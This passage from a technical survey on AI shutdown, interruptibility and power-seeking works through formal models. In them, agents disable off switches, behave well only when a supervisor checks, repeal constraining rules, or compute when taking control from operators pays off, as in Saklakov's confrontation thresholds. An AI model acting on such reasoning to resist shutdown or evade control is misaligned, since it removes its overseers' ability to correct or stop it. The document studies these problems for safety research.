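Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Empirical Sarsa prefers the simulation because it expects the supervisor to intervene in reality, but it doesn't learn that behaving well in simulation would prevent the intervention. The evolution strategy finds the policy of behaving well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

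But ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In another test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In a third, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which 90 percent of its actions were random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm can leave the switch alone and also avoid the whisky only if the designer treats the supervisor as an override and the whisky as part of the environment.

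In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) redraw the model so that the agent's decision affects the world only through an action that a human may have overridden. They note that ignoring how the override works is generally suboptimal. As with a permitted list, predictions therefore depend on whether the agent takes the controller into account. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform, and the controller intervenes half of the time at the right hub only. A perfectly patient agent then goes right with probability 0.50 if it ignores the controller and 0.30 if it takes the controller into account.

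### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had already looked for agents that don't treat interruptions as part of their task. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to shut it down and bring it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has a reason to stay indoors, which its designers didn't intend.

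In an MDP, their interruptions change the agent's policy as follows:

(1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s) + θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s)

I(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the agent should be interrupted in state s, and π_INT is the policy it follows during an interruption. The parameter θ limits the probability that an interruption takes effect. If I(s) is 1 and π_INT always takes the same action, this is the fixed override from earlier in this section, with q = θ.

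An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy, apart from the interruptions, approaches what would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold as θ rises to 1, but θ must rise slowly enough for the agent to explore. One suitable schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, which is 0.9 after 100 visits and 0.99 after 10,000. The agent must also take random actions with probability 1/√n.

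Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions but ordinary Sarsa is not. Their counterexample has two states and a discount rate of 0.5. Without interruptions, alternating between the states is worth 2 and staying in the first is worth 1.8. Interrupting the agent in the second state at least half the time reduces the value of alternating to at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. They fix this with Safe Sarsa, which, like Virtual Sarsa, values the next state by an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action actually taken.

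These proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes permanent shutdown and every fork in the running example, so the results apply only to pauses. Orseau and Armstrong also have a result without this assumption. It concerns an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. Even with interruptions, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. The shortfall is always measured from the agent's actual situation, so an agent that has made an irreversible mistake can still meet the standard.

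Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. One such algorithm, Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy, did adapt to overrides. Orseau and Armstrong also point out that scheduled interruptions may require a different solution. If an operator switches a robot off every night at two o'clock, the robot should not resist, but it should first put down whatever it is carrying.

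### When the controller is another player

A controller may also be another agent with its own goals. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends POWER to such cases. It covers games in which all players choose once, at the same time. A player's POWER is the best expected reward the player could get against the other players' fixed strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals.

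Their main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The sum of the players' POWER is at least this total, and equals it if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Suppose an agent moves to L1 or L2 while a guard, who cannot see the choice, watches one of them. The agent scores 1 if it goes to the unwatched state, and otherwise the guard scores 1. If the guard always watches L1 and the agent always goes there, the guard has POWER 1, and so does the agent, because it could win by switching to L2. If both choose at random with equal probability, each has POWER 1/2.

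Stavrianos and Turner leave games with several steps to future work. When the other player's policy is fixed, however, the extension is straightforward, because that player can become part of the transitions just as a controller can. If σ(b | s) is the probability that the other player takes action b in state s, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with

P̃(t | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · P(t | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the other player's actions. A controller that overrides the agent with probability q is a special case, in which the other player intervenes with probability q and otherwise does nothing.

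This no longer works if the other player responds to the agent's goal or policy. Suppose a guard at the right hub blocks one of the three final states and sends an agent that heads there to Hold. With independent uniform rewards, the hub's POWER depends on how the guard chooses:

- If the guard always blocks R3, the agent can still choose among R1, R2 and Hold, so POWER is 3/4.
- If the guard blocks a random state, the agent ends up in Hold a third of the time, and POWER is 2/3.
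- If the guard knows the agent's goal and blocks the best of the three states, the agent gets the second-best or Hold, whichever is better. POWER is 0.65, which is less than the left hub's 2/3.

A guard that knows the goal also breaks the pairing argument behind the theorems. The argument requires the right side to be worth at least as much after the swap as the left side was before it, but this guard blocks the copy of whatever made the left side good. The set of options then depends on the goal, while the proof assumes that all goals share one set. A guard that reacts only to the agent's current state and action does not cause this problem, because its fixed rule can still be built into the transitions.

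If both players keep adjusting to each other, the agent faces a fixed MDP only once their policies stop changing. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, study players who also want to limit the power others have over them. They measure one player's power over another by how much the first could lower the second's expected reward by acting against the second's interests for a single step. In one example, an action earns 3 if the other player cooperates and 0 if the other player attacks, while a safe action earns 2 either way. A player who subtracts λ times the other's power from its reward prefers the safe action once λ exceeds 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that every finite game of this kind has a set of policies that no player wants to depart from.

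Their measure also applies to a controller that could send the agent to Hold but currently never does. On the same scale as POWER, the controller has power 0.30 over an agent in the right hub and 0.25 over one in the left hub, because an agent in the right hub has more options and so more to lose.

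## Agents kept close to a reference policy

An outside rule can also leave the agent all of its options but penalize it for departing from a reference policy. Developers train language models this way. They start with a model that predicts human text, then reward it for good answers and penalize it for drifting too far from the original model, which serves as the reference policy. The penalty usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

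### A penalty on divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent chooses option y with probability π(y) and the reference policy chooses it with probability π₀(y), the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence of the agent's policy from the reference policy is 0 if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the agent ever takes an option that the reference policy never takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

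If u(y) is the utility of option y, the agent maximizes

Σ π(y) · u(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the utility:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(u(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for u(y) gives β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the agent's objective turns it into

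β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The agent cannot influence the first term, and the second is 0 only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this is the same calculation as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the utility as the evidence.

At any positive β, however weak the penalty, the agent gives positive probability to exactly the options that the reference policy might take. The permitted reachable set is therefore the set of states that the reference policy might reach.

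### When the reference policy favors shutdown

If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, the solution is the softmax choice described earlier, with β as the temperature. The argument that pairs up goals by swapping rewards then works as before. The short derivations below, which are not published results, cover the case where the reference policy gives shutdown a higher probability than the other options.

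Suppose the agent chooses directly among three of the final states in the running example: Off, L1 and R1. The reference policy gives Off probability 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Three goals each give utility 1 to one state and 0 to the rest. When the goal is L1, the agent still chooses Off with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 · e^(1/β) + 0.05)

| Penalty weight β | Chance of Off when the goal is L1 | Goals that make Off more likely than staying on |
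|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 3 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 3 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 49% | 1 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 1 of 3 |

At weights above about 0.35, the agent probably switches off, whatever its goal. Below that, two of the three goals make it more likely to stay on, as they do for a free agent.

To see why, compare the chances of Off and L1:

π*(Off)/π*(L1) = π₀(Off)/π₀(L1) · e^((u(Off) − u(L1))/β)

Swapping the two utilities reverses the sign of the exponent but leaves the reference probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy makes L1 at least as likely as Off, any goal that favored Off before the swap favors L1 afterwards, so the pairing still works. Here, though, the reference policy makes Off 18 times as likely as L1, so a goal favors L1 only if L1's utility exceeds Off's by more than β · ln 18, or about 2.9β. At β = 0.2, that is about 0.58.

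A smaller β makes the agent retargetable for more goals, but not for all of them. If the utilities are 0.01, 0 and 0, Off remains more likely at β = 0.2 whichever state has the 0.01. If two states have utility 1 and the other has 0, Off remains more likely under most of the three possible assignments at every positive β, because it is one of the two best states in two of them and the reference policy breaks the tie in its favor. So in this example, no positive β makes "most" utility functions, in the theorems' sense, favor staying on.

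The weight of 0.35 also applies to goals whose utilities differ as much as this scale allows. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent is more likely to stay on under most goals only when β is below about 0.06.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to stay near a reference policy, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A q-quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by expected utility. It follows the reference policy when q = 1 and approaches a maximizer as q nears 0.

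When the goal is L1, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 goes to L1 with probability 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. It splits the remaining probability between Off and R1 in their reference proportions, so it goes to Off with probability 0.85. The probability of Off falls to 0.47 at q = 0.1, and at q = 0.05 the quantilizer always goes to L1. For most of the three goals, the quantilizer is more likely to avoid Off than to go there only when q is below about 0.106.

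The main attraction of quantilizers is a limit on cost. No option can have more than 1/q times its reference probability. Suppose each option also has a hidden cost that is never negative and that the utility function leaves out. Summing over the options gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the reference policy

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the reference policy. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. This is because the agent does best by giving the best options as much probability as the guarantee allows before it considers any others.

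A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million. An agent that may diverge by 1 nat in total can raise that probability to about 9.5 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also diverges by at most about 1 nat, but can raise the probability only to 2.7 in a million.

The limit on probabilities also affects POWER. If the reference policy at each hub is uniform and q = 2/3, an agent in the right hub can reach its favorite final state with probability at most 1/2, and an agent in the left hub with probability at most 3/4. With independent uniform rewards, the right hub then has POWER 0.625 and the left hub 0.583. The right hub ranks higher, as it does for a free agent, but the gap is half as large.

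MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize resources if such plans had low probability under the reference distribution. A system that only has to meet a threshold might build a maximizer to meet it, and a quantilizer would avoid this too if the reference policy rarely did it. But if plans for gathering power are common in the reference distribution, a quantilizer may choose them even more often, because it samples from the best part of that distribution.

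People may also undo the limit on harm by running the system again whenever it does nothing useful. Suppose the reference policy does nothing with probability 0.9, does something useful and safe with probability 0.09, and does something useful but harmful with probability 0.01. If the useful plans rank highest, a 0.5-quantilizer causes harm with probability 0.02, which is the most the bound allows. But it does nothing 80 percent of the time, and if users resample until something useful happens, the chance of harm rises to 0.02/0.2 = 10 percent. To keep resampling safe, the reference policy would have to be safe on the occasions when it does something useful, which is a stronger requirement than being safe on average.

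Ordinary actions can have large hidden harms if large benefits offset them. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when the actions in the reference distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer can multiply the harms without violating its bound, and nothing guarantees that it will keep the benefits that made those actions acceptable.

### Small departures over many steps

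An agent that acts repeatedly can depart from its reference policy a little each time. Suppose the reference policy switches a machine off with probability 0.1 at every step. The chance that the machine is still on after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. An agent that never switches it off diverges from the reference policy by only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, per step. A limit of 0.11 nats on each step would allow the agent to keep the machine on with certainty.

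The divergence adds up to 5.3 nats over the 50 steps, so a limit on the total works better. With a limit of 1 nat, the agent could raise the chance of staying on for all 50 steps to about 31 percent. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) penalizes the total and proves that a policy falls short of the best penalized value by the penalty weight times the sum of its expected divergences from the optimal penalized policy at each step.

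Quantilizers have the same problem. If the agent's goal favors staying on, a 0.9-quantilizer that chooses separately at each step always stays on, because the reference policy does so 90 percent of the time. If it instead quantilizes over whole 50-step plans, it stays on throughout with probability at most 0.6 percent. Taylor identified that ordinary quantilizers can behave poorly in repeated decisions, and this is one example.

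### Reference policies learned from people

Designers often want an agent to stay close to what a trusted person would do, but they have only a model that imitates the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model doesn't ensure staying close to the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, the model presses it 1 percent of the time, and the agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is 0 and the person's is only 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

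In the three-option example, suppose a trusted person always chooses Off. A penalized agent whose reference policy is the person's own policy would choose Off at any positive weight. But suppose the reference policy is a model of the person that gives Off probability 0.9 because it has never seen the person in this situation. An agent with weight 0.2 and a goal of L1 then stays on 89 percent of the time.

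Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. They assume that the agent's utility is imperfect and that nearly maximizing it would be dangerous. One of their reasons is Turner and colleagues' finding that optimal policies tend to seek power.

The proof uses an event that is simple to describe and has never happened before. For every policy the imitator considers, there is another that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the agent's utility almost optimally. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator must give some weight to the possibility that the person will suddenly start acting like a maximizer. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, that weight is about one in a million. An agent that starts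 maximizing when the event occurs then incurs a total divergence of roughly 14 nats, however long it continues.

More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the events yet to occur take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A limit tight enough to be safe could therefore loosen only extremely slowly as the data grew.

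They also tested a language model, Mixtral, as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher in a chat, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the agent received a reward when those replies had positive sentiment. They limited the agent's total divergence in each conversation because a constant penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but a larger penalty kept the agent from learning much.

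With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of the 20 nats on the first few silences, after which unmodified Mixtral also predicted more silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated unmodified Mixtral better than this agent 89 percent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the share of empty replies rose, even though the average divergence per word fragment was lower.

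The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior while diverging little from the imitator's policy. It doesn't test the assumption that nearly optimal policies are simple in general, and Mixtral is not the idealized imitator in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points. The theorem shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit. To predict that an agent will use it, we must also assume the agent is capable enough to find it.

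Their proposed solution is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. But no one has found a practical way to build such an imitator, and the agent sometimes has to wait for a person to answer. The guarantee also protects only against things the person would never do, so the person being imitated must still be safe.

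### Too little and too much optimization

The cautious imitator improves the reference policy, but designers must also decide how far the agent may depart from it. Marklund and colleagues study this choice for agents that maximize a proxy, an imperfect version of what the designer wants. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes.

One of their theorems gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if a fully optimizing agent is to perform acceptably:

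information ≥ (1/p) · KL(v ‖ b)

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, b is a baseline for agents that optimize a goal chosen without any information about the designer's preferences, and p is a capable agent's best chance of achieving any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The theorem assumes that the designer's values for different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and independent of what the agent can bring about.

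If v is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which would not make a safe proxy impractical. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger requirement by suggesting that one outcome could take terabytes to describe and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The result also depends on the assumption that values are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. They prove a version in which outcomes within a group share a value, but the groups must still be independent.

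Their other main theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent penalized for KL divergence from a reference policy. This reference policy is a random choice among the policies that do best on average without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of these uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Under these assumptions, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some penalty weight give better results than the uninformed policies. The proof constructs a proxy by adding noise to a scaled-down copy of the true preferences, and shows that optimizing it a little raises the expected true value.

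The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how a moderate weight can do better than a very low or very high one. Suppose Off, L1 and R1 have true values 0.5, 1 and 0, but the proxy gives them 0, 0.8 and 1, so R1 is a loophole. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001.

| Penalty weight β | Off | L1 | R1 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.55 |
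| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 84% | 2% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 93% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 64% | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

The theorem guarantees that a good weight exists for some proxy, but not that designers can find it or that the gain will be large. In the example, they would need to know the true values to know to stop near 0.1. At that weight, the agent almost never switches off, although the reference policy does so 90 percent of the time. Designers who want the agent to switch off as often as the reference policy does would have to accept a lower average value or protect shutdown in some other way.

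## Rules whose force depends on what the agent does

Permitted lists, overrides and penalties restrict an agent only while they are in force, and in the examples so far the agent could not end them. That assumption is realistic for some systems. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them. The assumption is less realistic for an agent that can run code, control machines or talk to the people who set its rules.

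### Repealing a rule

Suppose that, in the running example, a rule forbids *right* at the start and the move to L2. The agent can then end up only in Off or L1. Now add a fourth action at the start, *repeal*, which the rule permits. It ends the rule and returns the agent to the start, from which it can reach any of the six final states. The results below are short derivations from the definitions, not published theorems.

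How often a perfectly patient agent with independent rewards prefers *repeal* depends on whether its goals take the rule into account:

- Suppose that ending up in L1 under the rule and ending up there after *repeal* are different outcomes with separate rewards, and likewise for Off. There are then eight final states, and six of them require *repeal*, so it is optimal with probability 6/8.
- If rewards ignore the rule, there are only six final states. The rule forbids the best one with probability 4/6, and the agent then strictly prefers *repeal*. With probability 2/6 the best one is Off or L1, and the agent is indifferent because it can get there either way.

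If rewards do not depend on the rule, this agent has no reason to keep it under any goal, because the options after *repeal* include all the options before it. Tarsney uses this inclusion relation to compare power. The rule also has no effect on how often shutdown is optimal if the agent can repeal it. Off is then optimal with probability 1/6, as for a free agent, compared with 1/2 if the agent cannot repeal the rule. The start state's POWER is 6/7 if the agent can repeal the rule or if there is no rule, and 2/3 if the agent cannot repeal it.

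An agent that discounts the future has to account for the step that *repeal* takes, since it delays later rewards. Suppose R1 has reward 1, L1 has reward x and all other states have reward 0. At γ = 0.9, L1 is worth 8.1x under the rule and R1 is worth 7.29 after *repeal*, so the agent repeals the rule only if x is below 0.9. At γ = 0.5, it does so only if x is below 0.5. An impatient agent may therefore leave in place a rule that a patient agent with the same goal would repeal.

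### How patient an agent has to be

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how patient an agent must be before it is worth removing the threat of shutdown. The agent earns the same reward at every step while it runs, here set to 1, and nothing after shutdown. Its operators shut it down with probability p at each step. Alternatively, it can take control from them, which Saklakov calls confrontation. This always succeeds and removes the threat for good, but it costs C as well as the current step's reward. The two options are worth:

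- staying under control: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- taking control: γ/(1 − γ) − C

If C is 0, taking control is better when γ exceeds (1 − √p)/(1 − p), or 1/(1 + √p). This threshold is 0.91 if the operators have a 1 percent chance of shutting the agent down at each step, and 0.99 if the chance is 0.01 percent. The table uses Saklakov's formula to show the largest C, in steps of reward, at which taking control is still worthwhile.

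| Discount rate | Chance of shutdown per step | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 1% | none |
| 0.5 | 50% | none |

These numbers are for an agent that cannot fail. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown, then with γ = 0.99, p = 1 percent and no other loss, the agent would make the attempt only if the chance of failure was below 49 percent.

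The model also treats p as fixed, although Saklakov acknowledges that it could depend on how much the operators trust the agent. At γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1, the agent has no reason to take control if p is below about 0.02 percent. Saklakov argues that if an agent would lose nothing by taking control, no stable cooperative arrangement exists, because rational operators would shut it down first. But operators who plan to do this raise p, which gives the agent more reason to act first.

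Saklakov's summary of the theorems on MDPs is stronger than the theorems. He writes that Turner and colleagues draw reward functions from a uniform distribution and prove that the optimal policy "almost surely" avoids shutdown, which means that the exceptions have probability zero. Turner and colleagues write, in a passage Thorstad quotes, that policies with the highest average reward "tend to avoid shutdown". Their theorem guarantees this for only half of each orbit, ties aside. Even the share of n/(n + 1) that Krakovna and Kramar use approaches 1 only as the number of alternatives to shutdown grows without limit. In the running example, the exceptions have probability 1/6 for a patient agent.

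Saklakov's own model supports the claim even less. It has only two final states: the agent is off or has taken control. If each had an independent reward, a perfectly patient agent would prefer to be off half the time. In the model, the agent always prefers to keep running because Saklakov assigns a positive reward to running and none to shutdown. The threshold is correct for goals of this kind, but it doesn't show how common they are.

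### Thornley's theorems

Thornley avoids counting goals by starting with an agent that already has some preferences. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show why this combination is hard to achieve.

In the setting of his First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. These actions change only the probability of a press. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent values the outcome at 1 if nobody presses the button and at 0 if someone does. Its three options are worth 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, so it tries to prevent the press. It would do the same if it valued the outcomes at 0.501 and 0.5, because trying has no downside. An agent that prefers to be shut down will try to cause the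 press.

The First Theorem doesn't require the agent to maximize expected utility, but the agent must meet six conditions:

- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available. Thornley calls this Option Set Independence.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two results.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between results it considers equally good.
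- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the consequences.

An agent with no preference about being shut down would leave the button alone, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer four facts in the short run to two in the long run, because it prefers four to three. Each of the six long-run outcomes can therefore be in at most one indifferent pair, so the agent is indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has a preference about at least 30.

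The Third Theorem covers cases in which the agent must give something up to interfere with the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, and doesn't care whether a step without discoveries comes before shutdown. If it can prevent a shutdown at the next step and discover 101 facts then, it will give up 50 facts now to do so. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices. Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent more useful but also harder to keep from interfering with shutdown.

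These theorems apply to agents with any goals, but they predict only that an agent will interfere with the shutdown button, not whether it will try to prevent shutdown or cause it. That depends on which outcome the agent prefers. Thornley uses the theorems mainly to guide the search for a solution, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions.

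### Rules that cover their own repeal

In the running example, forbidding *repeal* too removes the tendency within the model, because the agent then has no permitted policy that ends the rule.

However, someone has to enforce the ban on *repeal*. The ban is unnecessary if the agent physically cannot end the rule, and otherwise it works only if the agent has some reason to obey it. In 2026, laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic reported agents acting outside their authorized scope. These reports are evidence that real rules are not always enforced, but they are not evidence of the agents' motives.

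The ban also has to cover every way of ending the rule. Suppose there are 20 ways to do this and the rule forbids 19. If the remaining way is as reliable as the others, a perfectly patient agent can still reach all six final states, just as it could if the rule forbade none.

Designers might instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the rule, which would violate the last of Thornley's six conditions. He doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. If trainers penalize each method of interference they think of, the agent may learn to avoid those methods without becoming averse to interference in general. He adds that no simple formula determines what counts as manipulating a button, and that patient agents may use considerable resources to find methods that the training missed.

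The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose *repeal* bothers a perfectly patient agent as much as losing 0.5 of reward at every later step. If rewards are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and don't otherwise depend on the rule, the agent repeals it with probability 0.12, compared with 0.67 without the aversion. If the agent moves to an environment with rewards between 0 and 2 and its aversion stays the same, the probability rises to 0.33. Thornley has this kind of case in mind when he warns that an agent may encounter larger opportunities after training than during it.

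In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system should tolerate shutdown, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds new systems. The last two requirements call for the agent to act, so a list of forbidden actions could not easily include them.

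### Compensation for shutdown

A designer can also try to remove the agent's reason to interfere. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI may take control of the detonator, so Armstrong considers an AI that is indifferent to the detonation.

In the button example, the agent's utility is 1 if nobody presses the button and 0 otherwise. Suppose the designer adds 1 to the agent's utility whenever someone presses it. All three actions are then worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press or to cause it. This works only if the added amount is exactly 1. If it is 0.8, trying to prevent the press is worth 0.98 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.9. If it is 1.2, trying to cause the press is worth 1.18 and leaving the button alone is worth 1.1.

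The right size for the correcting term depends on what the agent could have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. Thornley notes that an agent with this term violates Option Set Independence, because its preferences change with the options available. He thinks the approach has some promise.

The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is on its way to R1 and the button is broken. Repairing it would take one step, which at γ = 0.9 would reduce the value of the agent's plan from 8.1 to 7.29, so the agent leaves it broken. For the same reason, the agent would break a working button if doing so saved a step. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore lists three requirements for a switch: the AI must not want to prevent people from pressing it, must not want to cause them to press it, and must want to preserve it even when the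 AI can modify itself. Compensation deals only with the first two.

*Human Control* (2023) models the problem as two decisions by the agent with a human instruction in between, and requires a solution to give the human non-negative expected utility. An indifferent agent can fail this test. It may have no reason to influence the instruction, but if the button is broken, it can still do something harmful that the human wanted to stop.

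Exact compensation can also make an agent careless about shutdown. If the agent gets the same value whether or not someone presses the button, its best plan is the one it would follow if nobody ever did. The robot that should put down its load before a nightly shutdown would then have no reason to do so. Soares and colleagues report that none of the proposals they examined had been shown to satisfy all of their requirements.

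In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent that values shutdown for its own sake. They argue that if such an agent learns how to escape human control, it will shut itself down instead of harming people, so the shutdown would also warn its designers about what it can do. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, which is the kind of interference that Thornley's First Theorem predicts for an agent that prefers shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem is not so serious.

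### Uncertainty about the goal

Compensation changes the agent's preferences about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead gives the agent a reason to want human advice. A robot wants what a human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has a plan of uncertain value U to the human, and it can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan, which is worth the average of U
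- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off

If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Suppose the plan is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Carrying it out immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, while waiting is worth 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. The robot therefore prefers to let the human control the off switch. If it were certain that the plan was good, waiting and acting would be worth the same, and it would have no reason to prefer waiting.

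*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.8 − 1.2e, which is better than acting only if e is below 1/3. If the robot's confidence that the plan is good rises to 0.98, it waits only if e is below about 0.04. As the robot learns what the human wants, the human must be more reliable for the robot to have a reason to wait.

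The robot may also know things that the human does not. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either player more information can make the AI wait more or less under the best joint policies. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how private information can lead a robot to avoid the switch. The robot has one of two plans, with equal probability, and the human can't tell which:

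- A sound plan is worth 3.
- A risky plan is worth −5 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human can see which value applies.

If the robot always waits, a human who sees that a risky plan would be worth −5 will stop either plan, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. The average result is then 1. If the robot carries out the sound plan immediately and waits only with the risky one, the average rises to 1.75. The robot then bypasses the switch half of the time, even though it has exactly the same goals as the human.

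Thorstad applies a similar idea about learning from people in his objection to Thornley's argument. He adds an earlier step in which a human can ask the agent to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent continues, so an agent that cares about the result may then want to be shut down. The agent may also care about obeying requests. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to.

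This reply works only if the agent's goal gives it a reason to care about the human's warning. An agent that is certain it wants R1 learns nothing useful from being told that R1 is bad for people. Thorstad responds that anyone who expects agents to ignore even emphatic warnings of catastrophe has to argue for that assumption. He points out that agents that sometimes fail to do what people want might still care enough to avoid a catastrophe. He is right that Thornley's theorems don't show that agents would ignore such warnings. But the off-switch game doesn't show how to train an agent that cares about them, because the robot in it wants what the human wants by assumption.

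*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this approach to another by treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. Every act comes with a shutdown instruction, and the AI may block it or defer to the human. The paper's title also mentions incomplete preferences, which Thornley explores as a separate remedy.

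### Agents that don't compare long runs with short ones

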